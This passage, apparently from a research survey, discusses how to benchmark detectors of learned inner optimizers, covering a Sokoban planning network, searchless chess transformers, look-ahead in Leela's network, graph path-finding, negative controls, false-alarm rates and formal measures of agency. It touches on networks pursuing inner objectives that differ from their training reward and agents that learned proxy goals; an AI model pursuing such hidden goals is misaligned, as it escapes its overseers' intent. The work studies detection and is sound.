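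Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others predict moves up to about 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two planned moves for the same square. If one box will cross the square going right and another will cross it later going down, a long-term channel stores the later move until the first box has passed.

In a simplified example of how the network builds a path, a row of eight squares has a box on square 2 and a target on square 8. To reach the target, the box has to move right from each of squares 2 to 7 in turn.

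| | Squares marked "box right" |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 and 7 |
| After one extension | 2, 3, 6 and 7 |
| After two extensions | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 |

The weights that read the board make the initial marks, next to the target and at the box. Small sets of convolutional weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then copy each mark one square further. Some extend paths forwards from boxes, and others backwards from targets. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activation from, for example, the "box right" channel to the "box down" channel. The turning weights are smaller, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. Many of the actual kernels are messier and fit this description only loosely.

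Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases the blocked end and allows another path to grow. To test this pruning, Taufeeque and colleagues found cases in 512 levels where part of a path had faded next to a negative square, and changed the negative value to a positive one. The path then survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes.

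When a box has two workable routes, both can appear at first. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a slightly stronger route grows while the other disappears. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels left both routes active.

This account also helped the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where paths faded before their ends met. In a family of zigzag levels, the network failed on every board larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve boards up to 25 × 25.

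### What the ablations and edits control for

To check their classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. They did this instead of setting the channels to zero because it keeps activations closer to those that occur in training.

| Channels that lost their stored activity | Fall in solve rate |
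|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The first and last rows aren't evenly matched, because erasing more channels should do more damage. The middle row corrects for this, and the path channels still matter about four times as much. But the test measures only how much the network relies on the memory stored in a channel. Eight of the 37 other channels hold the next move, which the network can recompute at every step, so erasing their memory does little damage.

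Edits to those eight channels have a large effect. Taufeeque and colleagues next tried to make the agent take a different action by changing activations, and counted how often this worked.

| What the experimenter edits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
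| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Activations along the box-movement probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Activations along the agent-movement probe's direction | 20.7% |

The top two rows are the weakest evidence of planning, even though they have the highest scores. Every agent, including the corridor's reflex network, has to compute its next move somewhere, and overwriting that result will change what the agent does. A detector should therefore count a high steering score as a sign of a planner only if the edited activations represent moves beyond the next one.

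The tests of channels and probes are of the same type but differ in how the experimenter locates the plan. No probe result corresponds exactly to the 88.1% for both groups of channels together. For boxes alone, channels scored 86.3% and probes 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. Channels had a much clearer advantage for the agent's movements, at 53.2% against 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without driving it. They attribute the agent channels' modest score to the test including cases where the agent is pushing a box, when these channels don't matter.

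### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim this evidence shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network does act in an environment, unlike the regression transformers. It also represents future moves and has some parts of a model of the game, since the extension kernels encode where a push takes a box and the negative activations mark impossible moves.

The harder requirement is search under an internal objective. The network develops alternative routes and drops some of them, which is closer to search than gradient descent on a single weight is. However, the alternatives are mostly fragments of paths that grow at the same time and compete square by square. Nobody has found a place where the network stores a total score for each complete plan. The 2024 study failed to find plan values, and the later study does not find them either, but reinterprets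 the strength of a path's activation as something like a value. A slide in a conference talk by Taufeeque and colleagues calls this "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

Calling the network an inner optimizer is reasonable if local competition between partial plans counts as search. However, *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires an explicitly represented objective, so a strict reading of its definition gives reason to doubt the label. A benchmark could include the network either way, as long as it states which definition its label uses.

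### What the planner is aiming for

The base objective is the list of rewards for boxes, completed levels and steps. If the path activations worked like a value function for that reward, longer routes should have weaker activations, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such relationship.

They tested this with a level in which a box could reach its target by a path of length 13 or one of length 7. They wrote both paths into the hidden state in advance, stopping each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. The six extra pushes would reduce the training reward by 0.6. When the researchers stopped the long path three squares short and the short path two, the network chose the short path.

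The network therefore favours the path that connects first. In ordinary play, all paths start from nothing and grow at about one square per operation, so the shortest usually connects first. The agent's apparent preference for short routes comes from the speed at which plans grow and is not encoded in the signal that selects between them. The evidence is a case study of one level, with a hidden state that the network might never reach by itself.

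The critic, another part of the network, probably does take length into account, because its estimates of future reward have to reflect the penalty for the remaining steps. Both studies suggest that it estimates this penalty by roughly counting the squares on the planned path. But the critic does not choose moves, so, as with the CoinRun agent, a detector should not infer the planner's objective from it.

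The inner objective has at least two defensible descriptions. The first is that the planner's goal is to get every box onto a target, whatever the length of the route, and its short routes are a by-product of how it searches. The second is that the planner approximately pursues the training reward, with the step cost built into its procedure because that was an easy way to satisfy it. The second description predicts the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels well, but the first better explains the test with the prepared paths and seems preferable for a benchmark of what the network represents. The answer key should still list the preference for short routes separately, as a property of the search, so that a detector that reports it gets some credit.

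Training the same design without a step cost, and with little or no discounting, would help show whether the agent's preference for short routes comes from the reward or the architecture. If the agent still chose short routes, the preference would come from the architecture.

### Gaps in the answer key

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse engineering as partial. They could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. These 21 are among the 37 channels whose stored activity made little difference, so they are unlikely to hold most of the long-term plan, though they may hold some of it. Predictions of the unlabelled channels' activations from the current board had an average correlation of about 16%, which rose to about 40% when the researchers added the agent's and boxes' future moves. The corresponding figure for the agent-movement channels was 51%. Some of the labels are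 also tentative. The researchers call one channel in the mixed group unclear and suggest that one of its squares might track value or elapsed time, which could matter to anyone looking for an objective.

The account also doesn't explain what makes the network switch from working on one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. The account is still far more complete than those for larger game-playing networks, such as the chess network in which researchers found look-ahead. But if a detector's result conflicts with the answer key in one of these gaps, the detector might be right.

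The main findings do not depend on a single training run. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 path and next-move channels, along with similar extension kernels, in each of four networks trained with other random seeds. In most of the networks, directions also suppressed one another. On the original network, the method agreed only moderately with the labels assigned by hand. The replication compared channels and weights but did not repeat the test with the two prepared paths, so it is uncertain whether the other four networks also ignore path length when they choose a path.

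Suitable negative controls are harder to find. In the original network, the weights behind the competition between paths formed within the first 19 million of about 2 billion training steps. Earlier checkpoints lack part of the planner, but they also play worse, so a detector could tell them apart by skill alone. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a larger network without recurrence, which solved 97.9% of ordinary levels. It cannot use thinking steps, but a probe could read its future box moves about as well as those of the recurrent network. Nobody has worked out how it arrives at those moves, so a benchmark cannot yet list it as a planner or as a control.

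## Strong play without search: the networks a detector should reject

The Sokoban network solves hard puzzles by planning routes, but a network can also play well without planning, so a detector can't simply measure skill. Training can do in advance the work that a planner would repeat at every move, which lets the network give good answers without working them out. The compiled lookup-table network is a tiny example, as it makes the same moves as the door planner without comparing any options. Chess is a harder test because it has far too many positions for a network to store an answer for each.

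### Imitating a chess engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through future moves. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

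On Lichess, an online chess site, the program reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.) Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: humans resign lost positions while other programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and other programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

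The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data, so it did not simply memorise its answers. The table compares the network with programs that search during play and with the evaluation network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
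|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network alone | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer plays much worse than its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether a larger one would close the gap. But a detector that judged by puzzles could not distinguish it from AlphaZero with a full tree search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a similar case at a lower level of play. The chess network ChessLFM gains about 310 Elo points from its own search but takes roughly 30 times as long per move. Three networks that use a single pass per move still score between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with search.

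Mistakes are not a reliable sign either. The transformer sometimes dithers in winning positions, switching between different ways to force checkmate. This looks like the behaviour of a network without a plan, but the training data would explain it equally well, because every forced checkmate was labelled as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. A planner with that objective would have no reason to prefer the quickest win. (In such positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves, so the ratings include a little outside help.)

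Weak play in unfamiliar positions doesn't rule out search either. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the transformer drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The transformer may be relying on patterns from ordinary chess, but a planner might also play badly if it had learned from ordinary chess how to evaluate positions.

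Because search needs many steps in sequence, Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network, keeping the number of weights the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, and 32 layers did no better than 16. A network that worked out moves layer by layer might show this pattern, but depth can help for many other reasons.

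### Later networks and the search around them

Monroe and Chalmers point out in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that scoring every legal move and taking the best amounts to a search of depth one. The program of Ruoss and colleagues therefore generates options, evaluates them and chooses one, but the choice happens in code outside the network, as it does in MuZero.

A network that outputs its move directly is a cleaner candidate for a negative control. Monroe and Chalmers trained one with 243 million weights on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself using search. It reached an Elo of 2347 with one pass per move, using about a thirtieth of the computation of the 270-million-weight transformer. Scoring every legal move with the same network raised its Elo only to 2385, so this outer search adds very little strength.

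*Chessformer* (2026) trains a 191-million-weight network that plays without search to imitate Leela, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses self-play to improve such a network beyond what it learned by imitation. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the word "grandmaster" because a network's rating depends so much on its opponents.

All of these networks play strongly without an external tree search, but that isn't enough to make them negative controls, because nobody has shown that their layers don't search internally.

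### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the tree search from Leela and studied the remaining network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They tested it for look-ahead, which means working out the consequences of future moves along at least one line of play. Search also requires comparing several lines.

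The transformer has one position per square of the board, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, the choice should depend on something stored at h4.

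"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not, since simple heuristics are less likely to solve these. It changed each board slightly, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. It then copied one square's activations from the run on the changed board into the run on the original board, the same kind of swap that InterpBench uses in training.

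At layer 10, copying the activations at the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that the network chooses a move divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a drop of 1.88 would reduce a 50% chance to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

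One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after its third move. This lowered the log odds of the network's top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect.

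Finally, a probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The random network is a weak control because it can't play chess. A better control would be a network that solves the same puzzles without looking ahead, but none is available. The edits to activations are therefore more convincing evidence than the probe.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela's network compares several lines. Their puzzles were unusually complex, so the results may not describe ordinary positions. They add that the DeepMind transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which is similar to Leela's network in architecture and strength, may also have learned to look ahead or search internally. If so, a benchmark that listed it as a negative control could penalise a detector that correctly flagged it.

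### Following more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles in which Leela's network split its probability about evenly between two first moves, each starting a different line of play. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that the network represents both lines.

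It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. When two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability. Each line could affect only the score of its own first move, with no comparison until the final step turns scores into probabilities. Cruz found that in puzzles where both lines involve the layer-12 head, the head appears to handle each line separately, which fits this explanation.

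He also probed for moves further ahead, and the probes could read the fifth move better, and the seventh slightly better, than in a random network. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. In two groups of three-move puzzles where the reply went to a different square, no single head had a strong effect. A detector tuned to that head would miss look-ahead that works differently.

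Cruz concludes that his methods cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A pattern matcher might also store information at h4, for example because a rook can reach that square and the enemy king is exposed there. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a strong network known to be a pattern matcher and see which of the same results it produces.

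### When the network ignores its look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They applied the final stage of Leela's network to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

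When they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these "forgotten" puzzles, they found similar signs of look-ahead. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. Most missed solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. To test this explanation, they changed the activations after one late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, however, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit probably did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Bolder play may simply suit chess puzzles, since many require a sacrifice.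 Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on only one network.

The training objective doesn't explain the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The late layers seem to apply a heuristic that works in most games to positions where it fails.

This makes it harder to use a network's mistakes to certify it as a negative control. Some of the forgotten puzzles were checkmates in two, which even a small amount of reliable look-ahead should solve, but a network that misses them may still contain look-ahead. As with MuZero's search, the answer key needs to record the presence of look-ahead separately from its influence on the move.

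For now, a benchmark should list the searchless chess networks as "unknown", like the agents that learned proxy goals. Researchers can still learn from running a detector on these networks, but they shouldn't count its reports as hits or false alarms.

### Two algorithms for finding a path

A network's algorithm is easier to work out on smaller tasks. Two studies of path-finding in graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by connections (edges), found very different algorithms.

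*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way edges. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next vertex on a path between them. The proposed algorithm stores, for each vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it, and merges these sets layer by layer. (It can also run backwards, storing the vertices from which each one is reachable.)

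The corridor shows why this is fast. If its connections run only from left to right, each cell initially stores just its right-hand neighbour. Cell 1 stores cell 2, and cell 2 stores cell 3, so merging their sets extends cell 1's reach to cell 3. By then cell 3's set extends to cell 5, so the next merge extends cell 1's reach to the end of the corridor. The reach can double with each layer, whereas values in the compiled planner spread by one cell per sweep. To choose a move, the network needs a neighbour of the start from which the goal is reachable.

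The evidence comes from changing individual attention weights and inputs, then reconstructing which operations contributed to an answer. This method found the merging algorithm in almost all test cases for the well-trained networks, and did not find it in an untrained one. The trained networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics. They learned to search reliably only when the training graphs ruled out shortcuts, and training succeeded less often as the graphs grew. Using larger networks did not help, so training may not be a dependable way to produce large planners for a benchmark.

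Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs with up to ten vertices and two-way edges. Their proposed algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, never works out where a sequence of steps would lead. It assigns coordinates to the edges and moves towards the goal in that space:

1. Build the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a point, and two points are joined if their edges share a vertex.
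2. Compute the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are joined, adjusted for how many neighbours each has.
3. Use some of the matrix's eigenvectors as coordinates, which tend to put closely connected edges near each other.
4. Among the edges at the current vertex, follow the one closest to any edge at the goal, and repeat from the new vertex.

The five-cell corridor has four edges, and one eigenvector is enough to place them. Their coordinates from left to right are 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1, up to a common scale. Suppose an agent is in cell 3 and its goal is cell 5, whose only edge is at −1. The agent compares how far its two neighboring edges are from that edge. The left one, at 0.71, is 1.71 away and the right one, at −0.71, is 0.29 away, so the agent steps right.

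The trained transformer was 99.42% accurate and the algorithm 99.32%. This is weak evidence that they work the same way, since any two good path-finders would have similar scores. Cohen and colleagues also appear to have used as many eigenvectors as each graph needed for the algorithm to succeed, which would inflate its score.

The internal evidence is better but mostly correlational. Distances between edges in the network's activations correlated at 0.92 with distances in the eigenvector coordinates, and some attention heads focused on edges at the current vertex and the goal. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a network would need more than 45 coordinates in its residual stream, one for each possible edge. Networks with 64 or more learned the task and one with 32 failed, but a network that small might fail for other reasons.

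Both algorithms find paths to a goal, but only the merging algorithm computes what lies several steps ahead, so a detector of look-ahead should accept the merging network and reject the spectral one. The spectral algorithm still compares several edges and chooses the one with the smallest distance. A detector that reports a choice among scored options in the spectral network would therefore be correct, so the answer key should list look-ahead and choice separately.

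The two kinds of published network also differ in number of layers, inputs and task, so comparing them would not be a fair test. An experimenter could instead use the interchange method behind InterpBench to train both algorithms into transformers of the same size. Tree-shaped graphs would suit this because only one route leads from the start to the goal, and the experimenter could keep only the trees on which both algorithms find that route.

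### Matching planners with controls

In a fair test, each planner would have a partner that behaves the same way without planning. Elo ratings are too crude for matching them. Ruoss and colleagues rated their 270-million-weight network above their 136-million-weight one, but *CHSM8* measured both against Stockfish and found the reverse, with 2505 for the larger network and 2584 for the smaller. Two networks with equal ratings may also win and lose in completely different positions. The partners should therefore make the same moves on the same inputs, including the same mistakes.

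Several kinds of control are useful, because each can expose a different error.

| Control | What it shares with a planner | Likely cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex that always steps right | Moves in the training corridor | The detector relies on correct moves |
| Compiled lookup table | Every move from the inner cells in one-door corridors | The detector relies on probes for future moves |
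| Spectral path-finder | Nearly perfect routes through graphs | The detector treats any comparison of options as look-ahead |
| Network with random weights | Size and architecture | The detector responds to the architecture |

The lookup table is a good check on the kind of evidence researchers found in Leela. Once the network has stored the door's position, a probe can read all of the agent's future moves, because they all point towards the door. A detector that relied on this probe would therefore wrongly classify the network as searching.

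The planner and the lookup table make the same moves in ordinary play but respond differently when their activations are swapped, so the interchange interventions described earlier should distinguish them correctly.

The test should be blind, like the audits of language models, and the experimenter should present the networks one at a time. Asking which network in a pair is the planner would be too easy, because a detector could rank every planner above its partner and still flag both. In practice, an unfamiliar network also has no partner to compare it with.

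### Error rates

Suppose one network in 20 contains an inner optimizer, and a detector catches 90% of optimizers but also flags 10% of the other networks. Among 1,000 networks, it would flag 45 of the 50 optimizers and 95 of the 950 others. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 32\%$$

If the false-alarm rate were 1%, about 83% of alarms would be correct. The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common inner optimizers are. A clean result is more informative in this example, because only about 0.6% of the networks that pass would contain an optimizer.

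Showing that a detector has a low false-alarm rate takes many controls. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of controls would still have about a 4% chance of raising no alarms on 30 independent ones, so a clean record on 30 controls rules out only rates of about 10% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 controls without an alarm.

Those controls also have to be of different kinds. Three hundred copies of the lookup table with different random seeds would mostly test whether the detector can reject lookup tables, and a detector that passed might still flag every spectral path-finder. The experimenter should report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of control, along with the number of networks of that kind tested.

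## Testing definitions and measures of agency on planted optimizers

Good play cannot identify an inner optimizer, but a formal definition of agency might, and an experimenter can test such definitions on planted networks.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The reflex network in the training corridor also fails the test. Stepping right is the best move there, but the network would step right wherever the door was.

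### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but it slips on ice a quarter of the time, and its position (X) is then the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it should start choosing left.

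An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, here D → X → U. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism for each variable, which sets how that variable depends on the variables that directly affect it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Because the mouse adapts to the ice and the cheese, the mechanisms of X and U each have an arrow to its decision rule.

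The mouse cares about the ice only because slipping can cost it the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it passes two checks. For the arrow from the cheese's location to the decision rule, they are:

- The decision rule still responds to the cheese's location after the experimenter removes any effect that U has on other variables.
- The decision rule stops responding once the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to everything that follows.

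This arrow passes both checks. The arrow from the ice fails the equivalent of the first check, because the mouse would stop adapting to the chance of slipping if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

Three algorithms use these ideas.

| Algorithm | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results of experiments that set variables and mechanisms | A mechanised causal graph with its terminal arrows marked |
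| 2 | A mechanised causal graph with its terminal arrows marked | A game graph, which labels each variable as a decision, a utility or neither, and shows which ones belong to the same agent |
| 3 | A game graph | The corresponding mechanised causal graph |

Algorithm 1 changes one variable at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draws an arrow to the remaining variable if its distribution changes. Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves the mechanism.

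Kenton and colleagues prove that running Algorithms 1 and 2 in turn recovers the true game graph. They also prove that Algorithm 2 reverses Algorithm 3, and that Algorithm 3 reverses Algorithm 2 under some further restrictions. The proofs rest on five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
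- An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

The assumption about maximising utility excludes most trained networks, and even the compiled planner violates it in a corridor too long for its three sweeps.

### Moving the door

In the corridor, D is the agent's step, X is its next cell and U is the reward for entering the door's cell. The mechanism of U is the door's location, so an experimenter can move the door and see which networks respond.

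| Experiment | Door planner | Lookup table that reads the door's position | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the door | turns round | turns round | keeps stepping right |
| Move the door when steps no longer move the agent | turns round | turns round | keeps stepping right |
| Move the door and retrain | turns round | turns round | turns round |

The planner adapts within one run because it reads the map. A table that stored only a move for each cell would need retraining, like the reflex. But the compiled lookup-table control also reads the door's position, so it turns round as quickly as the planner. The first experiment therefore shows which networks use the map, but not which of them plan.

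In the second experiment, Algorithm 1 checks that a response depends on its consequences. An agent that knew its steps had no effect would have no reason to care where the door was. The planner still turns towards the door, because its assumptions about what a step does are fixed in its weights and nothing in its input contradicts them. Algorithm 1 therefore leaves the arrow unmarked, and Algorithm 2 finds no decision in the network, even though the network was written as a planner.

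A programmer could fix this by adding an input token that indicates whether the controls work, and writing a planner that uses it. That planner would pass the test, but so would a lookup table with an extra row for the new token, because the test depends only on how the moves respond to changes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns more generally that people who judge by outward behaviour may call a system an agent even when its internal processes are nothing like an agent's.

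Even the reflex responds if it is retrained. If the door is in cell 1 throughout training, the new network will learn to step left. If the controls are dead throughout training, every move earns the same reward, so the door's location doesn't lead training to favour either direction. Kenton and colleagues accept the consequence that a reinforcement learning process is an agent while the frozen policy it produces generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in the search for inner optimizers, because an optimizing process produces every trained network, whether or not the network contains another one.

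### Which variables count as mechanisms

The verdict also depends on how the experimenter describes the situation. The improved planner reads both the door's location and whether its controls work. If the experimenter describes these two facts as mechanisms, the planner's decision rule changes with them and Algorithm 2 identifies an agent.

The experimenter could instead treat the door and controls as ordinary variables that the same network observes before it moves. The network then has one fixed rule, which maps each combination of door and controls to a step. Moving the door changes the step but not the rule, so no arrow enters the rule's mechanism and Algorithm 2 finds no agent.

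MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, identify a flaw in the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents*, which two of them had helped to write. The definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism, so two descriptions of essentially the same causal model can lead to opposite verdicts on agency.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the labels depend on which variables the model includes. If an experimenter leaves the reward out of the corridor's graph, the agent's position gets the utility label. In their actor-critic example, the algorithms find two agents when the variables are detailed: an actor that follows the critic's advice, and a critic that tries to make its advice match the reward. With coarser variables, they find one agent that pursues the reward. An answer key for a network such as the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic seemed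 to favour different things, would have to state the variables along with the labels.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score that needs no mechanism variables. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. To score a policy against a utility function 𝒰, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, and for each level take the most random policy that reaches it. These model policies range from perfect pursuit of 𝒰 through random behaviour to perfect avoidance. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the best of them predicts the system's choices than a uniform guess does:

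$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{m}}\in\Pi_{\mathcal U}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi^{\text{m}}(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π is the system's policy, Π is the set of model policies, D runs over the decisions, Pa_D is the information available for a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. In a single choice, a model policy picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random choice and grows as the policy becomes more competent.

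If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves:

$$\text{MEG}_{\Theta}(\pi)=\max_{\mathcal U\in\,\mathcal U^{\Theta}}\text{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)$$

An experimenter can also specify only a target variable, such as whether the agent reaches the door, and allow any utility function of that variable. Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant does not change the score, so a yes-or-no target requires checking only three functions: one with higher utility for yes, one with higher utility for no, and one with equal utility for both.

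In a corridor of three cells with the agent in the middle, the calculation involves one choice between left and right. Suppose the door is always on the right and the policy always steps right. The best model policy predicts this with certainty, which gives log 1 = 0, while a uniform guess gives log ½ ≈ −0.69. The score is 0 − (−0.69) = log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the maximum for two options. If the policy steps towards the door only 80% of the time, the best prediction gives 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, so the score is 0.19.

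| Policy | Score for the door when it is always on the right | Score when it is equally often on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Door planner | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lookup table that reads the door's position | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reflex that always steps right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Steps towards the door 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always steps away from the door | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Varying the door's position distinguishes the reflex from the planner and the table, but those two get the same score as each other in both columns. Their scores must match because the formula depends only on the policy, and the two networks have the same policy.

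MEG can also give a network a high score for a goal it doesn't have. When the coin shares the door's cell, every network gets the same score for the coin as for the door. When the coin is always at the opposite end, a network that seeks the door avoids the coin perfectly, yet still scores 0.69 for the coin, because MEG treats perfect avoidance as fully goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making such scores negative. Another solution is to place the door and the coin independently, which gives the door planner 0.69 for the door and 0 for the coin.

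Separating goals from means is harder. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables block every connection between a policy's decisions and the target, including any that runs through a shared cause, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. When the door is always on the right, the agent's position meets this condition. The door planner then scores 0.69 for both its position and the door, so the score cannot show that position is only a means, the distinction terminal arrows are designed to capture. When the door is equally often on either side, the door's location affects both the step and the reward, so the condition fails. The planner still scores 0.69 for the door but 0 for position alone, because it ends up on the left as often as on the right.

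### Scores on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The agent receives a reward of 10 for the goal, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square. They scored policies against this reward and against the best utility function they could find using a small neural network.

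In one experiment, the policies moved at random some of the time and otherwise acted optimally. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. With 50% random moves, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% they fell to about 0.01 and 0.09.

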